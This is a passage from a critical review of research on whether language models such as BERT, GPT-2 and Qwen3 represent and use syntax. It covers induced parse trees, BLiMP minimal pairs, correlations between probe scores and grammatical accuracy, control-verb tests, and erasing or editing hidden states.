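((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))

but once the algorithm has separated "some trees", it has to split off "grow" next and can never form the phrase "grow branches". Only one of the 14 possible binary trees for five words is out of reach, but the share grows with length. For ten words, the algorithm can build 2,327 of the 4,862 possible trees, fewer than half.

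The algorithm also favours right-branching trees. If the word scores are random, it is twice as likely to group the last few words of a sentence into a phrase as the same number of words at the start. This bias has a fairly small effect on F1 when the scores carry no information. In simulations on full-length Penn Treebank sentences, the expected F1 was 19.9% with the rightward bias, 18.3% when all trees were equally likely, and 16.8% with a leftward bias. But for an actual recurrent network, F1 fell from 47.0% to 33.8% when Dyer and colleagues put the highest-scoring word at the end of the left-hand part instead. The bias may not account for all of that drop, because the change also alters which gap between words a high score refers to.

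An ordinary recurrent network scored 47.0%, and a network specially designed to discover phrases had scored 47.7% with the same algorithm, so the special design explained little of its success. Scores like these can make a model appear to encode more syntax in English than it would in a language whose trees branch the other way.

This criticism applies less to the methods based on transformers. Kim and colleagues score the gaps between words, which allows every binary tree. Wu and colleagues reported an F1 of 42.1% with a right-branching bias and 41.2% without it. Other unsupervised parsers still have the problem. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) found that parsers of different designs disagree more than copies of one design trained from different random starting points. It combines several designs so that their biases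 partly cancel.

### Substituting words to isolate syntax

Two words may attend to each other for reasons other than syntax, such as referring to the same person or having similar meanings. Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, try to filter out this non-syntactic attention by changing the words while keeping the structure. In "just thought you'd like to know", "thought" can become "figured" or "knew" without changing the tree. Attention between two words should persist across these versions if it reflects syntax and weaken if it depends on the meaning of "thought".

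For each position in a sentence, BERT proposes replacement words, and a separate tagger keeps those with the same part of speech. The method averages the attention from that position over the new sentences, then computes a maximum spanning tree from the averages. In one example, attention in the original sentence linked "victim" to the determiner of "suspect", perhaps because the two nouns have related meanings. After substitution, the tree correctly linked "victim" to "attacked".

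Substitution improved UUAS only slightly overall. With ten replacements per word, BERT-base's UUAS at layer 10, where substitution helped most, rose from 44.3% to 46.4% on PUD and from 55.7% to 57.6% on short newspaper sentences. Layer 6 reached 57.3% on the newspaper sentences without substitution, so using layer 6 instead would have given almost the same result. Choosing attention heads using 1,000 annotated sentences made a far larger difference. Together with substitution, it raised UUAS on PUD to 62.0%.

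The trees agreed better with SUD (59.0%) than with UD (46.4%). Structural probes had agreed better with UD, and Jian and Reddy suggest that the two methods may recover different information. A simpler explanation may be that SUD more often links a preposition to the word before it, so trees that mostly link neighbouring words score higher under SUD whether or not they reflect syntax.

A stronger result comes from sentences like "The pilot that the minister likes cooks", where the verb "cooks" is next to another verb and far from its subject, so linking neighbouring words never finds the subject. The method linked the verb to its subject or the subject's determiner in 79.5% of such sentences. An earlier method, based on the statistical dependence between pairs of words, did so in 8.9%, although it had scored slightly higher on ordinary newspaper sentences (58.7% against 57.6%). Most of the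 method's success comes from attention rather than substitution, because Jian and Reddy got 71.1% from the original sentences alone.

### What the impact scores represent

Whether BERT has a syntax of its own depends partly on whether its trees differ from linguists' trees in a consistent way. Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, reproduced the Perturbed Masking trees for PUD and sorted their errors. In 58% of cases, the tree attached a word to a different head than UD does.

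Some of the differences make linguistic sense. In "browse at the morning market", the induced tree makes "market" depend on "at", as SUD would. But in over a third of the differences, the induced tree attaches a word to the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. In "then the commercial ends", even "the" depends on "ends" instead of "commercial". Treating determiners as the heads of noun phrases, as some linguists do, wouldn't explain this error, because "commercial" would then depend on "the".

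The errors were most common in embedded clauses. The trees misattached 24% of main-verb subjects, compared with 81% of subjects in relative clauses and 92% of subjects in clauses that serve as objects. In "projects include extending the district", the tree makes "district" the object of "include" rather than "extending". All major theories of syntax distinguish the objects of the two verbs, so the tree would still be wrong under a different annotation scheme.

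Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the main verb attracts so many links because it helps BERT predict words throughout the sentence. The method for building trees would reinforce this, because it looks for the word that most affects each word, without correcting for words that strongly affect all the others.

This tendency might also inflate Jian and Reddy's result if it occurs in attention. Their test measures only whether the main verb is linked to its subject, so a tree that attached every word to the main verb would get a perfect score.

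Buder-Gröndahl concludes that human grammar may be the wrong analogy for BERT. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the influence between words in BERT doesn't follow a dependency tree. Words can also influence each other through topic and meaning, and probes recover far better trees from the same kind of model. The study does weaken the idea that Perturbed Masking uncovers a coherent alternative syntax.

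### Do induced trees help with sentiment analysis?

Another way to defend an induced tree is to show that it is useful. Wu and colleagues tested this on aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which a system has to identify the opinion about a particular thing, called the aspect. In "great food but the service was dreadful", the opinion is positive for "food" and negative for "service". Their system gave more weight to words that are close to the aspect in a tree. They compared several trees on laptop and restaurant reviews, averaging five runs:

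| Source of the weights | Laptops, accuracy (%) | Restaurants, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No weights (a simpler network) | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| Distance in the sentence | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| Chain linking each word to the next | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| Tree induced from BERT | 76.0 | 81.2 |
| Parser tree | 76.1 | 81.0 |

The induced trees do about as well as the parser's trees, but so do almost all the other methods compared. The test sets contain 638 laptop examples and 1,120 restaurant examples, so the induced trees beat the chain by only about ten laptop examples and four restaurant examples. The rows for chain distance and sentence distance also differ by 0.8 points on laptops, even though the two distances are the same. Differences of that size are hard to attribute to syntax.

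The parser had a UAS of 94.5% on newspaper text, while the induced trees had 41.7% on PUD. Even allowing for the different texts, this is a large gap in syntactic accuracy, yet sentiment accuracy was almost the same. Sentiment accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a tree is syntactically correct.

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Does syntax matter?*, ran a broader comparison with three tree-based systems and six datasets. They used Perturbed Masking to induce trees from BERT and RoBERTa, both before and after fine-tuning, which here means further training on the sentiment task. The three systems themselves used fixed word vectors, so the trees were their only source of information from BERT or RoBERTa. The table gives average accuracy over the three systems on the English datasets, followed by two properties of the trees for the Twitter data:

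| Tree | Restaurants (%) | Laptops (%) | Twitter (%) | Links between neighbours (%) | Links from aspect to opinion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80.7 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 100 | 7.9 |
| BERT | 81.1 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 74 | 5.9 |
| RoBERTa | 81.2 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 72 | 5.4 |
| Parser | 81.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 51 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 81.6 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 67 | 5.1 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 82.5 | 76.9 | 74.4 | 49 | 3.6 |

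Before fine-tuning, induced trees were only slightly better than chains and worse than parser trees, most clearly on laptop reviews. Using BERT's trees on those reviews, Dai and colleagues got 73.8% with the same system that gave Wu and colleagues 76.0%. One possible reason for the difference is that Dai and colleagues used the tree-building algorithm that allows crossing links, which had also produced worse trees on PUD.

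After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's trees beat the parser's by an average of 1.1 points. Trees from a fine-tuned multilingual version of RoBERTa also beat the parser's in Dutch, French and Spanish. In those languages, even the trees from before fine-tuning were about as useful as the parser's, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the parsers being weaker there.

RoBERTa was fine-tuned on thousands of sentiment labels that the parser was not trained on, and its trees can reflect what it learned from them. Fine-tuning also changed the trees in a way that suits the task, moving aspects closer to opinion words such as "great" and "disappointed". We therefore can't infer that fine-tuned RoBERTa has better syntax than the parser.

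A link that helps sentiment analysis can be syntactically wrong. In "We sent the soup back because it was cold", "cold" reveals the opinion about the soup, so a direct link between "soup" and "cold" would help. But "cold" belongs to a separate clause, and a correct dependency tree connects the two words only through "sent". Dai and colleagues didn't compare the fine-tuned trees with a treebank, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the trees' syntax better, worse or neither. A more direct test would use artificial trees that link each aspect to nearby opinion words and otherwise form a chain. If these worked as well as the fine-tuned trees, the benefit wouldn't require good syntax.

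Distance to opinion words doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy either. On Twitter data, the trees from fine-tuned BERT put aspects further from opinion words than the parser's trees did, yet led to slightly higher accuracy. Dai and colleagues suspect that the informal grammar of tweets causes parser errors.

The benefit nearly disappears when the system uses RoBERTa directly. Fine-tuned RoBERTa with a small classifier and no tree reached 87.4% accuracy on restaurants, 83.8% on laptops and 77.2% on Twitter, well above all the scores in the table. Adding parser or induced trees raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points and in one case lowered it by 2.8. The trees had been useful mainly because they passed some of RoBERTa's knowledge to a weaker system.

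### Newer models and uses

Larger models can produce much more accurate trees if they learn from a treebank. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned to write out a dependency tree as a table, starting with each word's part of speech. It compares them with an earlier fine-tuning method, U-DepP. With U-DepP, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached a UAS of 90.7% and 92.0% on two releases of an English web treebank. Both methods teach models the annotation scheme from examples, so they produce parser trees rather than induced ones. Their scores measure how well a model can learn to parse and don't show what structure it had before fine-tuning.

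Other recent work uses the influence between words without trying to recover syntax. *Effective Unsupervised Constrained Text Generation based on Perturbed Masking* (2024) uses impact scores to find the word that fits its neighbours least well, then edits it. *DAPD* (2026) works with diffusion language models, which can fill in several blanks at once. Filling in two words independently is risky if each depends on the other, so DAPD estimates these dependencies from attention in the later layers. The researchers checked the estimates by training 30 small models on artificial data with known dependencies. The estimates form a graph of statistical dependence, which can contain loops and doesn't have to match any linguist's tree to be useful.

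## Comparing what probes recover with how models behave

If models rely on the trees that probes recover from their hidden states, then models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Researchers can test this without changing anything inside the models, by measuring tree accuracy and grammatical mistakes separately and checking whether they are correlated.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

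The usual test of a model's grammar is the minimal pair. The experimenter computes the probability that the model assigns to each of the two sentences, and the model gets the pair right if the grammatical one is more probable. For a next-word model, the log probability of a sentence is

log P(sentence) = Σₜ log p(wordₜ | all earlier words)

A left-to-right language model scores a sentence by adding up the log probability of each word given the words before it. The scores of "The dogs near the cat bark" and "The dogs near the cat barks" therefore differ only in the last term. For models like BERT, which don't predict words from left to right, researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

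The two sentences have to be nearly identical because probability depends on much more than grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical but which people are more likely to produce than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. The sentences in a minimal pair have the same length and topic, and almost all the same words.

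*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has become the standard collection. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of English sentences, and each set tests one contrast. A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set. Individuals chose the sentence intended as acceptable 88.6% of the time, and the majority did so 96.4% of the time.

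The sets fall into 12 broader phenomena. The table shows five of them, with the accuracy of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and of individual people:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical / ungrammatical | GPT-2 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 89.0 | 90.9 |
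| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 phenomena | | 81.5 | 88.6 |

A model that only counted sequences of up to five words scored 61.2% overall, so local word patterns are not enough to solve BLiMP. GPT-2's accuracy on agreement fell by 22 points when an attractor came between subject and verb, as "Cheryl" does in "The sisters of Cheryl bake", and its average for agreement doesn't show this drop.

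A good score doesn't always mean the model has learned the rule. The models of 2019 mostly detected an extra object in a clause after "what", but they failed on "Brett knew that many waiters find", where the object is missing. A model that had learned how "what" relates to the missing object should get both right. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise looking at several test sets before drawing conclusions about a phenomenon.

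*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticizes *BLiMP*'s templates for often producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure. The lack of variety is the bigger problem for comparisons with probes, since sentences with similar trees tend to get similar probe scores. Implausibility matters less because it affects both sentences of a pair equally.

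### Differences between phenomena

Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers, 11 of which reported each phenomenon separately. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for six phenomena that depend more on meaning, including quantifiers, negative polarity items and the rules for what a word like "himself" can refer to. Models that did well on one phenomenon usually did well on the others (the average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was 0.58).

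Results outside BLiMP are similar but less clear. Across more than 1,500 scores from 76 studies in 113 languages, models did better than average on agreement and worse on negation and on which verbs take which objects. However, one study supplied 77% of the agreement scores.

Probing studies show no such differences. Of the 147 in the review, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the share was about the same for every phenomenon. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further support for the view that a successful probe alone does not reliably show how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

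The mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks because the two results are on different scales. The behavioural scores are percentages of correct choices, while the review codes each probing study as a success, a mixed result or a failure, based on what its authors reported. A probe that recovers 60% of the links and one that recovers 90% can both count as successes, so this coding could hide real differences between phenomena.

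Publication bias could also hide them. If researchers tend not to publish probes that fail, the success rate will be high even for phenomena that are hard to recover. A BLiMP paper is less exposed to this problem, because a model's low score on quantifiers appears in the same table as its high score on agreement. But more than half of the papers in the review gave only an average. The 85% is therefore weak evidence of how often probes would succeed if researchers published every attempt. A fairer comparison would apply the same probes and minimal pairs to the same models.

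### Tree scores and grammar in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compares probe results with behavior in 32 models of up to eight billion parameters. Of these, 21 are next-word models such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, seven resemble BERT, and four are versions of T5, which reads a whole text before generating another. For each model, the researchers trained three syntactic probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, with dependency trees from a parser. They scored the structural probe and its orthogonal version by UUAS, and the head-word probe, which picks the word that each word depends on, by UAS.

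They subtracted each word's initial vector from its hidden state to reduce the influence of word meaning. For each model, they then chose the layer whose probe produced the best trees on newspaper text and applied that probe to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair.

Syntactic probe results could correlate with BLiMP accuracy simply because a better model may have better hidden states for every purpose. To check for this, the researchers added a control probe unrelated to trees. For pairs of words with the same part of speech, it predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors that ignore context. If the control probe predicts BLiMP accuracy as well as the syntactic probes do, the correlation gives no reason to credit syntax.

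The main analysis is a linear regression with one data point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (syntactic probe's score) + β₂ · (control probe's score) + error

The researchers fitted the regression with and without the control. The results below are for BLiMP as a whole, without the control. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

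| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.12 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 1.00 | −0.033 |
| Control (at the structural probe's layers) | 0.127 | 0.17 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes is statistically significant, and the structural probe predicts accuracy hardly better than the control. At the layers chosen for the head-word probe, the control was a significant predictor (p = 0.03), though its slope was only 0.043.

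### Anaphor agreement and other exceptions

The researchers repeated the regression for each of 13 phenomena, counting a verb's restrictions on the meaning of its subject and object as a separate phenomenon. For subject–verb agreement, where a correct tree should help most, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and the regression explained almost none of the variation. The same was true of questions and other sentences in which a word like "what" stands for a missing object.

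The only significant result was for anaphor agreement, the contrast between "themselves" and "herself". The structural probe explained 27% of the variation between models and the orthogonal probe 36%. Adding the control probe changed either slope little, so general differences in the quality of hidden states don't obviously explain the result.

There are still good reasons to doubt that trees are responsible. The control probe, which ignores context, explained 30% of the variation in scores on irregular verb forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle"). The researchers designed this probe to be unrelated to grammar, so an isolated correlation of this size evidently need not come from syntax. The head-word probe, which also recovers the tree, had no relation to anaphor agreement. The other two probes gave similar results, but this adds little evidence because they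 are variants of the same method and their scores are strongly correlated. Anaphor agreement is also an easy test, on which GPT-2 was nearly perfect in 2019. If most of the 32 models were close to the maximum, a few weak ones could determine the slope.

Several other slopes were sizable but not statistically significant. The slope was 0.40 for the rules on what "himself" can refer to, more than twice the slope for anaphor agreement, and 0.41 for negative polarity items. These could be real effects that 32 models are too few to confirm. But the slope for ellipsis was −0.42, so models with better trees did worse at leaving out words correctly. Better syntax would not be expected to have that effect, which suggests that slopes of this size can arise from other differences between the models.

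### Single links and single sentences

A tree's overall score can be high even if it lacks the one link that matters, so the researchers also tested that link directly. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", it is the link between "prints" and "aggravate". They used four sets of BLiMP that were hard for models in 2019. Two cover agreement with an attractor, and two cover sentences where "what" or "who" stands for a missing object. They left out pairs whose trees have no such link. For example, an auxiliary like "have" may agree with the subject, but Universal Dependencies attaches the subject to the main verb. Between 236 and 972 pairs remained in each set.

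For every pair, the study recorded whether the structural probe found the link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed for about 40% to 60% of pairs in most models, so the probe's result predicted the model's preference about as well as a coin toss would.

This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the rate of agreement depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If a probe finds the link in 40% of pairs and the model is right in 90%, the two can agree in at most half of the pairs, even if the model is right every time the probe succeeds. A low rate can therefore mean that one task is harder than the other. A more informative test would compare the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the rest.

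The last test comes closer to such a comparison, though it uses the whole tree. For each model and each of the 67 sets, the researchers compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model got right with that of sentences from pairs it got wrong. At least one model had significantly better trees for the pairs it got right in only 26 sets, and five or more models did in only eight. This test doesn't depend on comparing 32 different models, but the sentences in a set come from the same template, so their trees are similar and UUAS may not vary enough to predict anything. Also, when a model gets nearly every pair right, there are few errors to compare.

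### How much the null result can show

The data in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* don't settle whether how well linear probes recover syntax predicts a model's performance on targeted tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* concludes that it does not predict performance at all, and that tests like BLiMP remain the gold standard. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For the structural probe on all of BLiMP, the published fit implies a correlation of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57, so there may be no relation or a fairly strong one. For a single phenomenon, correcting for testing 13 of them raises the threshold to about 0.5.

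The models also differ too little in accuracy to show clearly whether it is related to how well probes recover trees. All of them are pretrained models that other researchers found worth using, and their BLiMP scores are close together. A comparison that included half-trained models might find that tree recovery and grammatical accuracy improve together. But that could be only because both improve with training, which the control probe is meant to detect.

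The comparison includes both models that see the whole sentence and models that predict the next word, which adds noise. Trees are easier to recover from models that see the whole sentence, so UUAS varies for reasons unrelated to grammatical ability. The method of scoring sentences also differs between the two kinds of model. A separate regression for the 21 next-word models would avoid both problems but would have even fewer data points.

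The researchers chose each model's best layer on newspaper text. Another layer might give better trees for BLiMP's short artificial sentences, and the layer with the best trees may not be the one that most affects the output. The probes scored in a similar range on BLiMP and newspaper text, so the change of text alone probably did not cause the null result.

These points do not make UUAS a good measure of grammatical ability. If a difference of a few UUAS points between two good models predicted which one makes fewer mistakes, we should have seen some sign of it in subject–verb agreement. The result does not show whether any single model uses a tree. If all 32 models relied on trees that were good enough for BLiMP, small differences in tree quality would not affect their accuracy.

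### Probes that look for grammaticality

Other probes recover something closer to what BLiMP tests. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from damaged copies made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Although its training included no minimal pairs, in six models with one to nine billion parameters it identified the grammatical sentence in BLiMP more often than comparing the model's own probabilities did. The classifier was apparently measuring more than how likely a sentence is, since its scores correlated only weakly with those probabilities (0.23 to 0.31) and it was worse than they were at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

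Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states at the end of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of grammaticality:

θ = (average for grammatical sentences) − (average for ungrammatical sentences)

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its centred hidden state points in the direction of θ. The examples came from the linguistics literature. Li and Kim tested the probe on BLiMP in 25 models. It worked on 13% of the 67 sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

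In small models, the probe was up to 13 points worse than the model's probabilities at choosing between the sentences of a pair, but in some large models it was up to 7 points better. The probe did better on some sets in nearly every model, and the probabilities did better on others, so neither measure captures everything the other does. The scores were lower than in the study by Wang and colleagues, which is not surprising because Li and Kim always used the last layer and did not tune the probe.

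These results limit what we can conclude from the null result for trees. Hidden states contain information about which BLiMP sentence is grammatical, and more of it is easy to extract from larger models. The structural probe tests whether distances between hidden states, after a linear transformation, match distances in the parse tree. A model could detect the error in "The dogs near the cat barks" even if its hidden states don't place "dogs" and "barks" one step apart.

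### "Promise" and "tell" in three languages

Comparisons across models can't show whether a particular model has the information it needs when it makes a mistake. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, examine this with sentences like these:

- John told Mary to leave. (Mary is to leave.)
- John promised Mary to leave. (John is to leave.)

A reader who always picks the noun nearest to "leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. Lu and colleagues wrote 48 such items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, with half of each kind. They tested seven models and measured three levels of access to the answer, always as a choice between the same two nouns:

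1. The output. They asked the model a question such as who is understood to leave, or had it choose between two paraphrases, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.
2. The readout. They took the hidden state *h* from an earlier layer and multiplied it by the model's own output matrix *W*, as if that layer were the last. The noun with the higher value in *Wh* is the answer. This needs no training.
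3. The probe. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of the nouns and the second verb, testing it each time on an item left out of training.

| Model | Output (%) | Best readout (%) | Best probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
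| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

"Instruct" marks models with further training to follow instructions. In every model, the probe did at least as well as the readout, and the readout did at least as well as the output.

In the most striking case, the probe gave the right answer for all 24 "promise" sentences, but Qwen3-14B itself chose the right paraphrase for only 14 (58%). It chose correctly for 96% of "tell" sentences, where the nearest noun is the right answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the answer but favours a shortcut when producing output.

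### How firm the gap is

The 58% depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When they presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results, Qwen3-14B got 94% or 96% of the "promise" sentences right, depending on the format. A third way of scoring gave 50%. Lu and colleagues say their test of option order rules out a bias towards one position, but the figures they cite for this come from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which stayed near chance. In Qwen3-14B, the answer can clearly reach the output, though it fails to under some ways of asking.

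The method also partly determines the order of the three levels. The output score is an average over two formats, the readout score is the best of all layers, and the probe score is the best of all layers and five combinations of words. Taking the best of many attempts raises a score even if there is nothing to find. With 48 items, the best of 200 independent random guessers would typically get about 70% right. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller. It could still account for the probe scores of 60% to 67% in Gemma and the instruction-tuned Llama, but not for scores of 100%.

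A more serious problem is that the first verb alone determines the answer, so a probe can succeed by associating "promised" with the first noun and "told" with the second, without any information about who leaves. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with each verb left out in turn. The German "promise" sentences all use *versprach*, so the probe had to classify them using only what it had learned from the other items.

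When the probe was tested on verbs it had not seen, its accuracy on "promise" sentences hardly changed for Qwen3-14B, falling from 98.6% to 97.2% at the layer tested, but it fell to 50% or less for the six smaller models. One of these, the smaller instruction-tuned Qwen3, had shown the largest gap in the study, with 25% accuracy for its output and 90% for the probe. That gap disappears because the probe got only 47% right on unseen verbs. The evidence for a hidden but correct answer thus comes only from Qwen3-14B. Even there, the probe may have found a difference in meaning between verbs of commitment and verbs of instruction, which is not quite the same as finding the understood subject of "leave".

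The small number of items also limits precision. Each "promise" sentence accounts for about 4 percentage points of the score, and Lu and colleagues' confidence intervals were 23 to 42 points wide. Claims about small differences, such as the effect of instruction tuning, need larger samples. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, instruction tuning lowered the output score by 8 points and the probe score by 10. In Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered them by 6 and 19 points. Proportionally, the output score fell more than the probe score in Qwen3 and less in Llama.

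### Why the two findings fit together

Both findings can be true because the two studies measure different things. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tests whether models from which probes recover better trees also have better grammar, while Lu and colleagues test whether a single model's hidden states contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Suppose one model separates "promise" from "tell" perfectly in its hidden states but uses the difference only half the time, while another separates them less clearly but always uses the difference. The second model could give more correct answers despite its lower probe score. If models vary in this way, probe scores will predict behaviour poorly even when every probe has found real information.

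The structural probe would not have detected the contrast Lu and colleagues tested. "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave" have the same links in an ordinary dependency tree, so a probe could reach a UUAS of 100% on both without showing who leaves. An extended version of Universal Dependencies adds a link for the understood subject, but the probes in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* did not use it. The behavioural tests also differ, because BLiMP compares the probabilities of sentences, whereas Lu and colleagues ask the model to interpret one. A wrong answer on their test may therefore reflect trouble with the question rather than with the syntax.

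The claim that syntax in language models is "weak" can mean two things, which need different evidence. If it means that the hidden states contain little syntax, Qwen3-14B is a counterexample for at least one distinction, and a poor answer to a question about "promise" is no evidence that the distinction is missing. If it means that the models have poor grammar, BLiMP is the relevant evidence, and the results vary by phenomenon. The null result across 32 models supports neither claim, because it concerns the link between UUAS and accuracy. That link is weak, so a model's UUAS of 80% gives little idea of how often it will choose "bark" over "barks".

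## Changing the hidden states to see whether syntax is used

A model can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

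For one recurrent network, the probe for tense was 82.8% accurate when training had made tense useless and 82.9% accurate when it hadn't, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were also close for the number of the subject (78.8% and 79.5%) and of the object (75.5% and 76.1%). Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same for both kinds of training. In an artificial version of the task, the network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter *c* appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance.

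None of these models was a transformer, and language models do need tense and number to predict verbs. But in any model, a probe can find a property that the model doesn't use, so showing that the model uses it requires intervening on the hidden states. Comparisons across models, such as *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, don't include this step.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased a property from BERT's hidden states and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. The procedure has four steps:

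1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Delete the directions in the hidden states that this probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining hidden states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

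Deleting enough directions of any kind lowers BERT's accuracy, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for masked words, which BERT had to predict from context. With nothing deleted, it predicted 57% to 58% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after erasing the property (%) | Words right after random deletion (%) |
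|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

BERT clearly uses parts of speech, especially for function words. Erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from its hidden states lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one case, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" after the erasure.

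Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels also matter for word prediction, but their evidence is weak. Each round of their procedure deletes one direction per label, so with 41 labels it soon uses up the available space. When the word being predicted was masked, the procedure deleted 820 directions. BERT-base's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so this removed everything, and random deletion did exactly the same damage. When BERT could see the word, the procedure deleted 738 directions, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% for random deletion. Both deletions nearly destroyed the model, so the 5-point gap between them is little evidence that it uses syntax.

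Phrase boundaries are easy to recover, but erasing them after BERT's last layer made almost no difference. Only the output layer comes after that, so this result doesn't show whether BERT uses them earlier. Erasing them in layers 5 to 7 did more harm, so BERT may use phrase boundaries halfway through but not at the end. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers could sometimes recover what it had erased from an earlier one.

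### Pushing hidden states towards a different tree

If erasing a property makes a model worse, the model needs something that was erased, but it might not use that information the way a grammar would. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) ran a more specific test with sentences that have two possible parse trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb is "were" if "the boy and the dog" is a single phrase, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. A model that uses the tree should predict a different verb when the tree changes.

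The researchers first trained a probe to predict distances in the dependency tree from the hidden states *z* at one layer of BERT. They then chose one of the two trees and measured how far the probe's predictions were from it. Ordinary training would reduce this loss by adjusting the probe. They left the probe alone and adjusted the hidden states instead, in many small steps:

z ← z − η · ∇ loss(probe(z), chosen tree)

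where η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *z*. When the loss stopped falling, they ran the remaining layers of BERT on the edited hidden states. The words of the sentence never changed, so any difference between the two trees in BERT's predictions had to come from the edit.

In layers 4 to 21 of the 24-layer BERT-large, editing towards the tree with the plural subject made plural verbs more likely than editing towards the other tree did. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the main clause still needs a subject, such as "she", if the dog scratched the vet, but an adverb such as "suddenly" fits if "the vet" is the subject of "ran". Editing towards either tree made the words that fit it more likely.

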